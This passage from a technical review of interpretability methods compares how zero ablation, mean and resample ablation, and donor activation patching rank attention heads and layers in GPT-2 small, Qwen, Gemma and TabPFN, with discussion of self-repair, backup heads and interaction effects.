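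Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, isolated the effect of the final normalisation by ablating a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M. This small language model runs its attention and MLP layers in parallel within each block, so no later head or MLP layer receives the ablated head's output. Only the final normalisation could offset the loss, and they found that it did. They also measured the change in the normalisation factor under resample ablation, so inserting a natural vector doesn't always avoid this effect.

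### Self-repair

Self-repair is the wider phenomenon in which later parts of the network change after an ablation and partly restore the output. The importance score measures only the remaining damage, so it understates the ablated component's contribution. If later heads restored 4.0 of the 5.0 that component A contributes in the example, A's zero-ablation score would be 1.0 and A would rank below B.

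*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured self-repair on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had identified three name-mover heads that write the correct name to the output, and eight backup heads that do more of this work when the name movers are missing. Ablating all three name movers reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues repeated the ablation but held the backup heads at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backup heads' increased contribution had helped preserve the answer.

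Single-component ablation can misrank both kinds of head. A name mover scores too low because the backups compensate for its loss, and a backup scores low because the name movers are still working when the researcher ablates it. Gong and colleagues prove that a backup can even be impossible to distinguish from an irrelevant component. In their example, the logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + [\,q + (1-q)\,a_b\,]\,w,$$

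where $w$ is the direction that supports the answer, $a_b$ is the backup's activation, and $q$ is 1 if the primary component is present and 0 if it isn't. With $q = 1$, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of $a_b$. Ablating the backup has no effect, and neither does a small change in its activation. With $q = 0$, the whole contribution along $w$ depends on the backup.

A better replacement vector doesn't help because, with $q = 1$, the formula gives the same output for every value of $a_b$, whether zero, a mean or a donor's activation.

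### Backup heads under four replacement rules

Gong and colleagues propose a score that compares two states of the network. They first measure how much the logits change when they ablate head $u$ in the intact network. They then ablate a known primary set $S$, here the three name movers, and measure how much the logits change when they ablate $u$ as well. Writing $z_M$ for the logits after ablating the set $M$, the score is

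$$\mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) \;-\; \mathcal{E}(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}).$$

The function $\mathcal{E}$ is a squared magnitude that gives more weight to tokens with high probability under the intact model. A backup has a high score because its effect grows once the primary set is gone, while a head that matters equally in both states has a score of zero.

They tested how well this score and ordinary single ablation pick out the eight backup heads from the 141 heads outside the primary set. The ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

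| Score | Zero | Mean | Resample | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0.603 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.699 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.963 |

The Gaussian rule draws a random vector with the same mean and spread as the head's real activations. Replacing zero with the mean improves single ablation by 0.150, but the conditional score still improves on single ablation by at least 0.221 under all four rules. Changing the baseline therefore reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. None of the four rules uses a matched donor, but the argument from the formula above also applies to donors.

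Greater damage to the model doesn't by itself explain the gain. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused, the ROC-AUC fell to about 0.40. Normalisation doesn't explain the gain either, since holding the normalisation factors fixed raised the ROC-AUC from 0.941 to 0.983.

The method has limits as a general replacement for single ablation. A researcher must already know a primary set, and even on this well-studied circuit, only four of the top eight heads were documented backups. In twelve further tests, the score's rank correlation with directly measured repair was positive in eleven but averaged only 0.123.

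### Zero ablation as an uncontrolled dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, explain self-repair differently. They argue that the components that seem to compensate were already counteracting the ablated component in the intact model, and that the ablation merely makes them counteract it less.

They describe every replacement by how far it moves a component from its value on the receiver towards its value on the donor. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the two values and $\Delta$ the donor's value minus the receiver's. Writing the value $v$ in place of the receiver's gives the dose

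$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

The dose is +1 when the component is left alone, 0 at the midpoint, and −1 at the donor's value. Under zero ablation, the dose is $2m/\Delta$, which depends on the component. The doses in the three-component example are as follows.

| Component | Midpoint $m$ | Difference $\Delta$ | Dose under donor patching | Dose under zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
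| A | 4.9 | −0.2 | −1 | −49 |
| B | 0.0 | −4.0 | −1 | 0 |
| C | −2.5 | −6.0 | −1 | 0.83 |

Donor patching moves each component by $\Delta$, the difference between its values on the two inputs. Zero ablation moves A 25 times as far as that, B half as far and C a twelfth as far. Multiplying the donor-patching scores of 0.2, 4.0 and 6.0 by these factors gives the zero-ablation scores of 5.0, 2.0 and 0.5. A zero-ablation ranking therefore compares components that have moved by different multiples of $\Delta$. In an additive network, dividing each zero-ablation score by its factor would recover the donor-patching ranking. This correction is impossible for a component that writes the same value on both inputs, because $\Delta$ is zero and the factor is undefined.

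Mean ablation also gives unequal doses. If the reference set has equal numbers of both kinds of input, the average dose is zero, but a pair with a small $\Delta$ can receive a large dose. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in absolute value. When resample ablation draws a random input from such a set, an input of the receiver's kind gives a dose near +1, which changes almost nothing, and an input of the other kind gives a dose near −1.

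The formula is exact for a single neuron because its activation is one number. An attention head writes a vector, and the zero vector might not lie on the line through the head's outputs on the two inputs. When it doesn't, the dose describes only the part of the change along that line.

#### How later units respond

Ahmad and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models judged whether statements were true or false, and each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 52.7% to 56.6% of the total effect on the answer. They set the core to several doses and measured how much later units contributed at each dose.

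To measure a unit's contribution, they replaced its activation with its value on the partner statement and recorded how far the score for the right answer fell relative to the wrong one. For the partner run, they gave the core the corresponding dose from the other side of the midpoint. Between the receiver's value and the donor's, the contribution of unit $r$ followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda, \qquad |\lambda| \le 1.$$

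The term $\mathrm{own}_r$ doesn't depend on the core. The unit passes on the core's signal if $\gamma_r$ is positive and opposes it if $\gamma_r$ is negative. Ahmad and colleagues call an opposing unit a counterweight. Weakening the core also weakens a counterweight's opposition, so its contribution rises. A researcher who compares only the intact and ablated runs would see this rise and conclude that the unit had compensated for the ablation.

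Of the 81 later units they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. This proportion may not be typical, since they selected units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. They fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then predicted the results at +½ and −½. The median error was 9% of the unit's range of response, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Because the new doses lie between the fitted ones, these predictions show that the response is smooth, but other smooth curves might fit as well. Beyond −1 the response levels off, so component A's dose of −49 is far outside the range where the line holds.

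They repeated the test on GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, using two name movers, heads 6 and 9 of layer 9, as the core. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The steepest slope belonged to head 7 in layer 10, one of the heads that make the correct name less likely, and was seven times as steep as the next steepest. Mean ablation put head 6 outside the tested range on 40% of prompt pairs and head 9 on 8%, so one method can give quite different doses to two heads with the same role in the same circuit.

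Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't rule out true backups that switch on only after an ablation. Such backups would fit the proof by Gong and colleagues. But the documented backup heads already contributed 0.57 to the logit difference before Gong and colleagues removed anything, so as a group they were not fully dormant. Both accounts imply that an ablated component's score includes the response of later components. Ahmad and colleagues add that the size of this response depends on the dose, which zero ablation does not control.

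Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the response they tested for its effect. Together with Gong and colleagues' frozen-normalisation result, this suggests that most of the apparent compensation on these tasks comes from other components.

### The interaction term in donor patching

Donor patching also depends on the state of the rest of the network. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, separate out this dependence using four runs. Write $Y_{cd}$ for the output when the component has its activation from the corrupted prompt $d$ and the rest of the network runs on the clean prompt $c$, and define the other three in the same way, with the component's prompt second. The two directions of patching then measure

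$$\text{noising} = Y_{cc} - Y_{cd}, \qquad \text{denoising} = Y_{dc} - Y_{dd},$$

and the difference between them is the interaction term

$$\mathrm{INT} = Y_{cc} - Y_{cd} - Y_{dc} + Y_{dd}.$$

In an additive network, this term is zero and both directions give the same score. In general, it measures how much the component's effect changes when the rest of the network runs on the other prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda's small logical circuits are special cases in which one direction finds a component that the other misses.

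Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derive a limit on its size. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ the change in everything that reaches later layers without passing through the component, and $\Psi$ the output as a function of the residual stream. Then

$$|\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max\|\nabla^2 \Psi\|,$$

where the last factor measures how sharply $\Psi$ curves between the four runs. Similar prompts keep the first two factors small. If the later computation is linear, up to a constant, then the last factor is zero and the term disappears however different the prompts are.

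Measurements on GPT-2 small's attention heads fit this pattern. The table gives the rank correlation between noising and denoising scores.

| Task | How the clean and corrupted prompts differ | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word, singular or plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | The names exchanged | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A gendered word | 0.603 |
| Greater-than (completing a later year) | A more substantial change | 0.513 |
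| IOI | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |

The correlation was lower in larger models, falling to 0.15 for IOI with unrelated names in GPT-2 medium and to 0.10 for the greater-than task in GPT-2 XL.

Head 9 of layer 9, a name mover, shows how large the interaction can be. With unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, copying the head's clean activation into the corrupted run (denoising) raised the logit difference by 2.575, the most of any head. Copying its corrupted activation into the clean run (noising) lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, ranking it 12th. Four backup heads that behave like name movers ranked between 4th and 12th under denoising, but between 15th and 128th under noising. Self-repair can therefore distort a ranking even when the replacement activation comes from a real prompt, as it does with ablation.

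Denoising has the opposite weakness. Nine heads that detect the repeated name or pass on information about it ranked in the top 26 under noising, but only one of them did under denoising. The corrupted prompt had no repeated name, so these heads' clean activations had little effect there. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore treat the interaction term's size and sign as evidence about what a head does, and don't recommend subtracting it.

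They also ablated heads in groups, and the results complicate the account of backup heads. When they removed the name movers, the effect of each of three of the four backups that behave like name movers changed by at most 0.02. One of these three, head 1 of layer 10, was also among the heads with no measurable slope in the test by Ahmad and colleagues. Other backup heads became more important. For example, the effect of head 2 in layer 10 rose from 0.05 to 0.31. The label "backup" therefore covers heads that respond in different ways, and a low single-component score doesn't show which kind a head is.

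The interaction term has no direct counterpart in zero ablation. It compares the component's activations on two prompts, and there may be no prompt on which the activation is zero. But the curvature that causes it affects zero ablation too. If a replacement moves the residual stream from $z$ to $z + d$, the output changes by approximately

$$\nabla\Psi(z)^\top d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top \nabla^2\Psi(z)\, d.$$

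For component A, $d$ has size 5.0 under zero ablation and 0.2 under donor patching, so if the curvature is the same, the second term is 625 times larger under zero ablation. A nearly constant component can therefore score high under zero ablation both because its level is high and because the zero vector moves later layers far from their usual state.

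## How closely do the two rankings agree in measured comparisons?

The most complete comparison of the two rankings is still Li and Janson's 2024 test on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Later studies cover fewer components, compare zero ablation with mean ablation instead of donor patching, or report effect sizes without ranking the components.

### All 156 components of GPT-2 small

Li and Janson scored all 144 heads and 12 MLP layers under six replacement rules, using the prediction losses defined in the previous section. Each donor sentence is the receiver sentence with its names replaced by random, distinct ones. Counterfactual mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over these donor sentences.

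They used donor patching as the reference and calculated how well each other rule reproduced its order.

| Rule | Rank correlation with donor patching | Typical change in rank | Average loss per component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0.590 | 41 places | 0.0584 |
| Mean ablation | 0.825 | 27 places | 0.0405 |
| Resample ablation | 0.828 | 26 places | 0.0559 |
| Counterfactual mean ablation | 0.833 | 26 places | 0.0412 |
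| Optimal ablation | 0.907 | 19 places | 0.0035 |
| Donor patching | 1 | 0 places | 0.0296 |

The third column follows from the second if the correlation is Spearman's, the usual choice. For $n$ components whose ranks differ by $d_i$ places between two lists, Spearman's correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

so the root-mean-square change in rank is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)(n^2-1)/6}$. With 156 components, two unrelated orders would differ by about 64 places on this measure. Zero ablation's 41 places is therefore closer to an unrelated order than to a perfect match, and switching to a mean removes about a third of the disagreement.

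The last column shows that how closely two methods agree on the size of the damage doesn't determine how closely their rankings agree. Zero and resample ablation do almost the same average damage (0.0584 and 0.0559), but resample ablation's ranking is much closer to donor patching's. Optimal ablation's ranking is the closest of all, even though it does only about an eighth of the damage that donor patching does.

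For the median component, the optimal-ablation loss is 88.9% of the donor-patching loss, as the previous section noted, but the average optimal-ablation loss is only 12% of the average donor-patching loss. The averages differ this much because the components with the largest donor-patching losses have far smaller losses under optimal ablation. The two methods can therefore agree on effect size for most components but disagree widely about the few with the largest effects, which are usually the ones a researcher wants to interpret.

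Li and Janson publish correlations but not the component scores, so readers can't tell which components change rank the most. The correlation of 0.590 might also differ if the donors swapped the two names' roles.

The correlation for resample ablation probably also depends on the dataset. Li and Janson's IOI sentences come from several templates, so a randomly drawn sentence can differ from the receiver at nearly every token. In their Greater-Than task, the model has to complete sentences such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. These sentences all share one template, so a random draw changes only the subject and the year and is almost a matched donor. Resample ablation did relatively little damage on Greater-Than and a relatively large amount on IOI.

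### What a correlation of 0.59 allows at the top of the list

A rank correlation over 156 components gives the ten most important ones very little weight. If zero ablation and donor patching rank the first ten identically, a correlation of about 0.50 among the other 146 gives an overall value of 0.59. The overall value is also 0.59 if the first ten swap places with the components ranked 115th to 124th and the rest keep their ranks, even though the two top tens then have no components in common.

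Two rankings can be highly correlated and still have different top components. If the only difference is that the first ten components swap places with the next ten, the correlation is 0.997, yet the two top tens have no components in common. Optimal ablation's correlation of 0.907 with donor patching therefore doesn't guarantee that the two methods select the same leading components.

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) reports an example of the more favourable case. It scores the heads of Llama-3.1-70B by patching each one in turn and by attribution patching, a faster method that estimates the same effects from gradients. The Spearman correlation over all heads was 0.60, almost the same as in Li and Janson's test. Yet the two top-20 lists overlapped by 95%, the top 50 by 90% and the top 150 by 91%, and the Pearson correlation between the scores was 0.983. One would expect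 this pattern if a few heads have large effects and the rest have effects so small that minor errors change their order. The paper concludes that attribution patching is good enough for selecting heads but that the complete rankings aren't interchangeable.

Two rankings can share most of their top heads and still place one head very differently. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison on GPT-2's IOI task, where attribution patching recovered 19 of the 20 heads with the largest patching effects. It missed head 11 of layer 4, which detects repeated tokens. That head ranked 7th by patching and 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

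Both papers compare an approximation of patching with patching itself, and neither changes the baseline from a donor to zero. They show one pattern that can produce a correlation of about 0.6, but Li and Janson's 0.590 could just as well come from a different one. A few components that write large constants would change the top ten much more than any amount of reordering among weak heads.

### Replacing many components at once

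Li and Janson also compared the rules on circuits, small subsets of the model's internal connections that should reproduce its behaviour on their own. They split GPT-2 small into 32,491 connections, kept a chosen subset, and replaced the activations passing along the rest. For IOI circuits of 1,000 connections, the lowest loss with optimal constants was 32% lower than with donor activations, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with randomly drawn activations. The best circuit under mean ablation therefore has about 1.8 times the loss of the best one under donor patching, and the best one under resample ablation has 5.7 times the loss. For single components, the ratios from the averages in the table above are only 1.4 and 1.9. The gaps in loss between the rules are thus larger when a researcher replaces most of the network at once.

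The choice of replacement rule also changed how manual circuits compared with automatically selected ones. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss 29% below that of the manual IOI circuit. Under mean ablation, resample ablation and donor patching, automatically selected circuits with fewer connections had losses 84–85% below the manual circuit's. On Greater-Than, the reductions were 42% under optimal ablation and 70–84% under the other three methods.

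Li and Janson take this as evidence that the other rules overstate the manual circuit's faults, because the circuit came from a careful study of the mechanism and arguably contains the important components. This is plausible but assumes that the manual circuits are nearly right. They also fitted the constants separately for each circuit, and a fitted constant might make up for something that a circuit wrongly leaves out. The comparison did not include zero ablation, so it only adds evidence on how donor patching compares with means and random draws.

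### TabPFN

Outside language models, the clearest example of the two rankings disagreeing on the top component comes from Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*. TabPFN-2.5 is a transformer that takes a table of labelled rows and one unlabelled row and predicts the missing label in a single pass. The regression version has 18 layers, each with three heads that move information between the columns of a row, for a total of 54 such heads.

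Gupta and colleagues used two artificial datasets. In Multiplication, each row has three random numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the label is $ab + c$. In Pairwise-50, the label is the square of the sum of 50 random numbers. For patching, they shifted the values of some columns to create a corrupted input, ran the model on it, and inserted one head's activation from the clean run. They also ablated each head, but they don't specify the replacement value in the main text, so it may not have been zero.

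The table gives the layer at which each head number had its largest effect. Effects marked σ are in standard deviations, and percentages show how much of the gap between the corrupted and clean predictions patching closed.

| Dataset | Head number | Peak under patching | Peak under ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0 | Layer 13 (0.228σ) | Layer 13 (0.015σ) |
| Multiplication | 1 | Layer 12 (0.196σ) | Layer 12 (0.016σ) |
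| Multiplication | 2 | Layer 6 (0.228σ) | Layer 0 (0.076σ) |
| Pairwise-50 | 0 | Layer 5 (13.2%) | Layer 15 (0.023σ) |
| Pairwise-50 | 1 | Layer 17 (−25.5%) | Layer 17 (0.035σ) |
| Pairwise-50 | 2 | Layer 13 (−18.5%) | Layer 16 (0.074σ) |

The two methods agree on the peak layer in three of the six combinations of head and dataset. They agree for heads 0 and 1 on Multiplication, but only for head 1 on Pairwise-50. They disagree for head 2 on both datasets.

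Gupta and colleagues describe these as profiles of three heads, but head 2 in layer 0 and head 2 in layer 6 are separate components. The two methods disagree more sharply on Multiplication when the results are treated as a ranking of 54 components. Ablation ranks head 2 of layer 0 first, with an effect roughly five times that of any head in the other two profiles. Patching ranks it below head 2 of layer 6 and head 0 of layer 13, which tie at 0.228σ. The layer 0 result changes little with sample size, from 0.078σ on 64 rows to 0.076σ on 512.

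A head with a high level and a low contrast would produce this pattern. Gupta and colleagues don't report how much the head's output varies, but they do report attention entropy, which is near 0 when a head concentrates on a few columns and near 1 when it spreads its attention evenly. They cite head 2's low entropy of 0.21 at layer 6 as independent support for the patching result. But head 2's entropy at layer 0 is almost as low, at 0.22 on Multiplication and 0.24 on Pairwise-50, so entropy gives little reason to prefer one method's choice over the other's. Head 0 of layer 0 also has an entropy of 0.22, and ablating it has almost no effect.

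Caution is also needed because the patching here is denoising, which differs from ablation in the starting run as well as in the inserted vector. For the two heads with negative percentages, inserting a clean activation moved the prediction further from the clean one, so they count as peaks only if the sign is ignored. The corruption also sets the scale of the patching scores, so one can compare the positions of the peaks across the two methods but not their heights.

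### A circuit in a pretrained language model

Khemais's theorem about level and contrast, and his tests of it on small transformers, didn't settle whether the two methods also diverge in a model that wasn't built for the test. Khemais (2026) examined this in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*. He used five pairs of IOI sentences, each with different names, in which the two people exchange roles.

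For each pair, he used patching to search the model's 336 heads and 28 MLP layers, adding one component at a time up to a limit of six. He then zeroed all six together and compared the effect with that of patching them. He found 18 distinct components across the five circuits. Head 9 of layer 25 appeared in all five and another component appeared in four, but most appeared in only one.

His main measure, the dissociation gap, is the absolute difference between the share of the output that patching restores and the effect of zeroing the same components. The gap ranged from 0.224 to 0.852, and he concludes that the two interventions never coincide on these circuits.

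This is a difference in size, and some of it would arise even if the two methods ranked every component identically. When two people exchange roles, the contribution of a component that tracks those roles changes sign, so its contrast is about twice its level. If a circuit consisted entirely of such components, patching fully recovered the behavior, and both effects were on the same scale, the gap would be about 0.5 even though the two rankings would be the same. Khemais also patched into the corrupted run but zeroed in the clean one, so the gap combines the effect of the replacement with that of the starting run.

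His second measure is more informative. He zeroed the circuit on both sentences and recorded how much of the original difference between their outputs remained. In an additive network, if patching the circuit restores a fraction $r$ of the difference, the other components together account for $1 - r$, and exactly that fraction should remain after zeroing.

| Names | Restored by patching ($r$) | Dissociation gap | Predicted remainder ($1 - r$) | Measured remainder |
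|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary/John | 1.000 | 0.678 | 0.000 | 0.245 |
| Alice/Bob | 0.963 | 0.489 | 0.037 | 0.224 |
| Sarah/Tom | 0.999 | 0.546 | 0.001 | 0.168 |
| Anna/Mike | 1.000 | 0.852 | 0.000 | 0.761 |
| Lucy/Sam | 0.673 | 0.224 | 0.327 | 0.396 |

The measured remainder is larger than the predicted one in all five cases. The prediction already allows for any difference between level and contrast, so the rest of the network must respond differently to the two interventions. The gap is especially large for Anna and Mike, where patching six heads restores the whole difference, but the model still shows 76% of it after the same six heads are zeroed on both sentences.

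The effects of zeroing were not additive either. In the three circuits that contained both a head and an MLP layer, Khemais zeroed one of each, first separately and then together. The joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by 7%, 12% and 33% of their combined size.

These results don't rank components under zero ablation. Khemais chose the components for their patching effects and mostly zeroed them as a group, so the results could not include a component that only zero ablation would have found. They are evidence that the size of an effect in a pretrained model depends on the method, but they cover only one task and five sentence pairs.

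### Zero against mean, without a donor

The Gemma-2-2B experiment described earlier does compare individual heads. Its author trained a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits an activation vector into thousands of features, only a few of them active at once. The author then picked the feature that responded most strongly to repeated words. The test used 2,000 artificial sequences in which a token recurs and the model should repeat whatever followed it the first time.

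| Head in layer 12 | Change in the feature, zero ablation | Change in the feature, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | About 0% | +14% |

When the heads are ranked by effect size, head 2 moves from last place under zero ablation to first under mean ablation. The other three keep their relative order, but their effects shrink to a fraction of their former size and change sign. A researcher looking for the head that drives the feature would choose head 3 after zero ablation but would have no candidate after mean ablation, because no replacement noticeably reduces the feature.

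In the same experiment, ablating head 6 reduced a second feature, which responds to parallel phrasing, by about 30% under both rules. Head 6 also affected how accurately the model completed the sequences more than any other head in the layer, although it ranked third or fourth for the first feature. The choice of output measure can therefore change a ranking as much as the choice of baseline does.

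The finding covers one layer of one model. The author reports the same qualitative result with three separately trained autoencoders, but the percentages come from a single run. The experiment did not test donor patching or resample ablation. In the additive model, mean ablation amounts to averaging over donors, so zero ablation would probably disagree with donor patching in a similar way when the donors resemble the reference set. A matched donor could still give a third ranking. The same limit applies to the mean-ablation check in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*.

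### Where the methods agree

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) tests donor patching directly and finds results close to those of mean ablation. For nine tasks, the paper intervenes separately on 1,024 heads in each of two reinforcement learning checkpoints, one dense and one 75% sparse. It replaces a head's output with either a reference mean or the activation from a counterfactual prompt of the same length, usually one with a different correct answer. Both interventions are scored by the change in loss on the clean prompt's answer, so the comparison is better matched than those on TabPFN and Qwen.

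The paper selected ten heads for each task using a separate score, then counted how many of these 90 selections were among the 100 heads with the largest measured effects. In one checkpoint, the count was 31 for mean ablation and 32 for counterfactual patching. In the other, the counts were 46 and 39, respectively. Random selection would give about 9. Both methods therefore support the selected heads to a similar degree.

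These totals of 31 and 32 hits among 90 selections don't establish that the two methods ranked the heads alike, because the two sets of hits could be almost identical or have nothing in common. Li and Janson's nearly equal correlations with donor patching, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.828 for resample ablation, also don't establish that those two methods agree as closely with each other. Two lists can be equally similar to a third but less similar to each other.

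The paper also compares, for each task, the ten heads with the largest effects in the dense checkpoint with the top ten in the sparse one. The overlap, measured as the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads in the two lists, was 0.00585 under both mean ablation and counterfactual patching. If this is an average over the nine tasks, the lists shared a single head in a single task. A researcher using either method would conclude that the leading heads in the two checkpoints are almost entirely different.

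Similar agreement appears when researchers select a group of heads with one method and test it with the other. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, zeroing the heads selected by patching generally reduced accuracy more than zeroing randomly chosen heads, both when the model answered without intermediate steps and when it received bare equations. But in these settings, zeroing the heads selected by the random-activation control reduced accuracy nearly as much, so it is unclear how much of the agreement depends on what the donor contained. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* also selects heads by a patching score, then zeroes progressively larger sets of them on clean prompts. It treats zeroing as a separate test of behaviour because restoring one activation in a corrupted run and removing many from a clean run are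 different interventions.

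## Why did one early layer rise to first place under donor patching?

*Beyond Importance*, a June 2026 preprint by Guo, Du and Chen, avoids a weakness of the comparisons on TabPFN and Qwen by applying donor patching and zero ablation to the same components, on the same prompts and from the same starting run. The components are the 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small. On factual recall, the first MLP layer ranks ninth under zero ablation and first under donor patching. But the two rankings also combine the effects on individual prompts differently, and this explains the layer's rise better than the change of baseline does.

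### How the study scores a layer

The prompts come from CounterFact, a dataset of statements that link a subject to an answer through a relation, such as a building and the city it stands in. The output measure $Y$ is the logit difference, which averages 2.71 in the intact model. The correct answer has the higher logit on 91.2% of prompts. Guo and colleagues overwrite a layer's output only at the final token, where the model predicts the answer.

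They use 500 pairs of a receiver and a donor. For each pair and each layer $g$, they run the receiver once with the donor's activation in place of the layer's output and once with the zero vector. The two scores are

$$S_{\text{donor}}(g) = \frac{\text{mean of } (Y - Y_{\text{donor},g})^2}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad S_{\text{zero}}(g) = \frac{\text{mean of } (Y - Y_{\text{zero},g})^2}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

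and their signed difference is $\delta(g) = S_{\text{donor}}(g) - S_{\text{zero}}(g)$.

The score's denominator is $2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, the average squared difference between the outputs of two prompts drawn independently from the same pool. A score of 1 therefore means that overwriting one layer changes the output as much as replacing the whole prompt with an unrelated one. Guo and colleagues treat any score above 1 as a sign of an off-distribution activation and exclude the layer. This happened for 3 of the 72 combinations of layer and task they tested, none of them in factual recall.

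To choose donors, they describe each prompt by its value of $Y$ and the size of each layer's direct contribution to the logits. They standardise these numbers and draw the donor from the ten prompts closest to the receiver. This matches the donor to the receiver by how the model answers, but the donor can have a different subject, relation and last word. The procedure is therefore closer to resample ablation within one task than to the one-word changes used for IOI.

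### The reversal

The first MLP layer (layer 0) had a donor score of 0.181 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.24). Attention layer 9 came second with 0.044. The first MLP layer's $\delta$ was +0.103, so its zero score was about 0.078. Guo and colleagues report that its donor score was 2.31 times its zero score.

| Method | Rank of the first MLP layer among 24 |
|---|---|
| Donor patching | 1 |
| Zero ablation | 9 |
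| Direct logit attribution | 11 |
| AtP* | 13 |

Direct logit attribution counts only a layer's direct contribution to the logits, not its effects through later layers. AtP*, Kramár and colleagues' method, uses gradients to estimate the effect of donor patching, so the layer's low AtP* rank can't come from using zero as the baseline. It may come from the linear approximation, which has to cover all the layers after the first. Guo and colleagues tried two other ways of averaging the AtP* scores, and the layer still ranked between 9th and 14th.

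The early layer's first place under donor patching looks secure. It ranked first in three runs with different random seeds, each time scoring three to four times as high as the runner-up. The lower places are less certain, because the main text reports an identical top three in all three runs, while the appendix reports that second and third place varied.

### One intervention, two averages

The first MLP layer's ninth place under zero ablation conflicts with the caption of an appendix table on mean ablation. According to the caption, the layer ranks first under mean ablation, as it does under donor patching and zero ablation. The table uses a repeat run with slightly lower donor scores. The zero scores below follow from the table's values of $\delta$.

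| Replacement | First MLP layer | Attention layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Donor activation | 0.170 | 0.038 |
| Mean over the prompts | 0.103 | 0.027 |
| Zero vector | 0.078 | 0.009 |

Other numbers in the preprint confirm the caption. The lowest $\delta$ among the 24 layers on factual recall is −0.007, so no layer's zero score exceeds its donor score by more than 0.007. Every layer except the first MLP layer has a donor score of at most 0.044, and therefore a zero score of at most 0.051. The first MLP layer's 0.078 is higher, so it also ranks first under zero ablation when the score is the mean squared change.

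The ninth-place ranking must therefore come from a different summary of the zero-ablation effects. The pruning check in the preprint's last appendix uses the average drop in the logit difference, which puts attention layer 0 and MLP layer 8 in the first two places. The ninth-place ranking almost certainly comes from this average or a close variant.

The two summaries can disagree because the mean squared change has two parts:

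$$\text{mean of } (\Delta Y)^2 = (\text{mean of } \Delta Y)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\Delta Y).$$

Suppose zeroing one layer lowers the logit difference by 0.3 on each of ten prompts. The average drop is 0.3 and the mean squared change is 0.09. Zeroing a second layer lowers the logit difference by 2 on one prompt, raises it by 1 on another and has no effect on the other eight. Its average drop is 0.1, but its mean squared change is 0.5. The first layer ranks higher by average drop and the second by mean squared change, even though both rankings use the same intervention.

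The first MLP layer resembles the second layer in this example, at least under donor patching, for which Guo and colleagues report scores by relation. Its score was 0.93 for facts about who owns something, 0.57 for occupations and 0.35 for genres, but only half of the 22 relations scored above 0.10. Squaring gives the few strongly affected relations most of the weight.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) found a similar gap when testing an explanation of head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, one of the heads that work against the correct name in IOI. The test kept only the head's lowering of the logits of words already in the text. This behavior accounted for 82% of the head's effect on the loss when increases and decreases could cancel, but 45% when the researchers used absolute changes, because the head makes almost as many predictions worse as it makes better.

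The first MLP layer's eight-place gap disappears when both interventions use the squared score. The layer then ranks first under both, although the size of its score differs by a factor of 2.31. Ranking the layers by average drop under donor patching as well would complete the comparison and could show whether the baseline matters more under that summary.

Even with the squared score, the intervention does seem to change the order lower in the ranking. Attention layer 9 is second under donor patching, but its zero score is only 0.009. MLP layer 11 has the lowest $\delta$, −0.007, so its zero score is 0.007 above its donor score. It overtakes attention layer 9 under zero ablation if its donor score is above 0.002. That is very likely, since it ranked fourth when Guo and colleagues reweighted the donor pairs to balance the relations. This reversal would be due to the replacement vector, but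 both layers have small effects.

### Content and substrate

Guo and colleagues interpret $\delta$ with a model that splits a layer's output into a part that varies between prompts, called content, and a constant part, called substrate. Write $C$ for the mean squared effect of the varying part on the output and $N$ for that of the constant part. If the effects are approximately linear and the two parts don't interact, then

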